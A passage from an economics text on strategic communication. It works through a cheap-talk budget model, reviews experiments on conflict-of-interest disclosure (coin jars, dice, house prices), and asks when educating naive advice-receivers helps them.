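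Gesche (2021), in *De-biasing strategic communication*, shows that when senders find lying costly, disclosure often makes messages both more informative and more biased. This benefits rational receivers but harms naive ones and those who delegate the decision. Whenever disclosure has this effect, full disclosure is socially inefficient.

A variation on the budget example illustrates how disclosure can increase bias. Suppose the right budget is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and the adviser's payoff is

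2βy − (m − x)².

She always wants more spending, and β measures how strongly. The second term is her penalty for lying. Only she knows β, which is also normally distributed, with average 5 and standard deviation 2.5. Naive receivers are too rare to influence her. If a strategic receiver raises his spending by s for each extra million she claims, she overstates by sβ.

Without disclosure, a high claim may mean that the right budget is high or that β is high. The strategic receiver therefore adds only 0.8 million for each extra million the adviser claims, and she overstates by 4 million on average. If she has to disclose β, he can work out the overstatement exactly, so he adds the full million. Exaggeration now has a larger effect on him, so she overstates by 5 million on average. His expected squared error falls from 3.2 to zero, but the expected squared error of a receiver who takes the claim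 literally rises from 20 to 31.25.

### Experiments on disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator, who saw the jar only briefly and from a distance. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was above the true value. In some sessions, a note under the suggestion disclosed the conflict of interest.

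| | Shared interests | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but estimators discounted by only a further $2.67. Their errors were significantly larger, and the fall in their pay was just short of statistical significance.

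This differs somewhat from the deception in the models, because most people undervalued the jars and the exaggeration partly corrected their mistakes. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but estimators lost money because individual estimates were further from the truth in both directions. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), the same team reported a second experiment that avoided this problem by using house prices in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better. Estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

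*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is strategic, since an adviser who expects her client to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate. In a follow-up study, many advisers did this, though a smaller group toned down their advice for fear that clients would dismiss it. The second is moral, since participants judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict. The models of naive receivers leave out this moral effect, which could arise even if every receiver were strategic.

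Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people follow advice they distrust. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the client picked the worse die. Of the clients whose adviser recommended the worse die, 52 per cent chose it when they knew nothing of the conflict and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. They trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt more pressure to take it, because refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. Fewer followed the bad advice when someone else disclosed the conflict, when they could choose in private or when they had time to think.

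These clients understood the conflict of interest and complied anyway, so they were not naive in the models' sense. Teaching them about incentives would not have helped much, but a cooling-off period did.

Loewenstein and colleagues cite two other experiments in which disclosure helped. In one, clients could punish biased advisers, and in the other, many rounds of feedback taught clients how to respond. They doubt that punishment or repeated feedback is practical where bias is hard to detect. A second opinion helped in one of their own studies, but only when clients got both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict of interest, and that adviser's advice was clearly biased.

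Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or analyst may sincerely believe biased advice, which makes the bias harder to allow for. Competition for clients may help more than disclosure. Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect in a later coin jar experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They concluded that mandatory disclosure could make matters worse and might be unnecessary when advisers compete.

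### When the warning about education holds

The case against partial education depends on one equilibrium. In the running example, the two-interval outcome can also be an equilibrium if at most half of receivers are naive. Naive and strategic receivers then both lose 3.08, so educating naive receivers changes nothing. This equilibrium needs the odd beliefs described earlier, which makes it less plausible, but Ottaviani and Squintani do not prove that people would play their equilibrium instead.

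The size of the harm also depends on squaring the errors, which gives great weight to the few people who overspend by a lot. Suppose instead that receivers care about the absolute size of their errors and the adviser's preferences stay the same. Nobody's behaviour changes, because with uniform states the midpoint of an interval is still a strategic receiver's best choice. As the naive share falls from a half to a quarter, the average error rises only from 0.98 to 1.10, whereas the average squared error almost doubles. If claims had no upper limit, the average error would be exactly b whatever the naive share, so partial education would concentrate the harm on fewer people without adding to the total.

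The model also assumes that the adviser knows the naive share and adjusts to it. If she still thought half of her clients were naive after the course had cut the share to a quarter, she would keep overstating by 2. Until she noticed the change, the course would lower the average loss from 1.81 to 0.96 and leave nobody worse off.

If an adviser could tell her clients apart, she would give each naive client the figure she wants him to spend, leaving him with a loss of 0.93, and play the two-interval equilibrium with each strategic client, leaving him with a loss of 3.08. A naive client who visibly became strategic would therefore be worse off, though he wouldn't harm anyone else. He would benefit from learning only if he hid it from her.

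It is still unclear whether real senders exaggerate more when their audience becomes more sceptical. A level-k adviser would not, because her message does not depend on the share of naive receivers. If real advisers behave the same way, partial education would simply help those who received it. The coin-jar experiment is the closest evidence that senders do exaggerate more, but disclosure may also have led advisers to exaggerate by easing their consciences. Evidence from the American stock market in 2002 hints at the opposite response. Small traders became warier of "buy" ratings after the scandals, and analysts gave more "sell" ratings. But regulators were pressing the banks at the same time, so the change may be weak evidence of how analysts respond to a warier audience.
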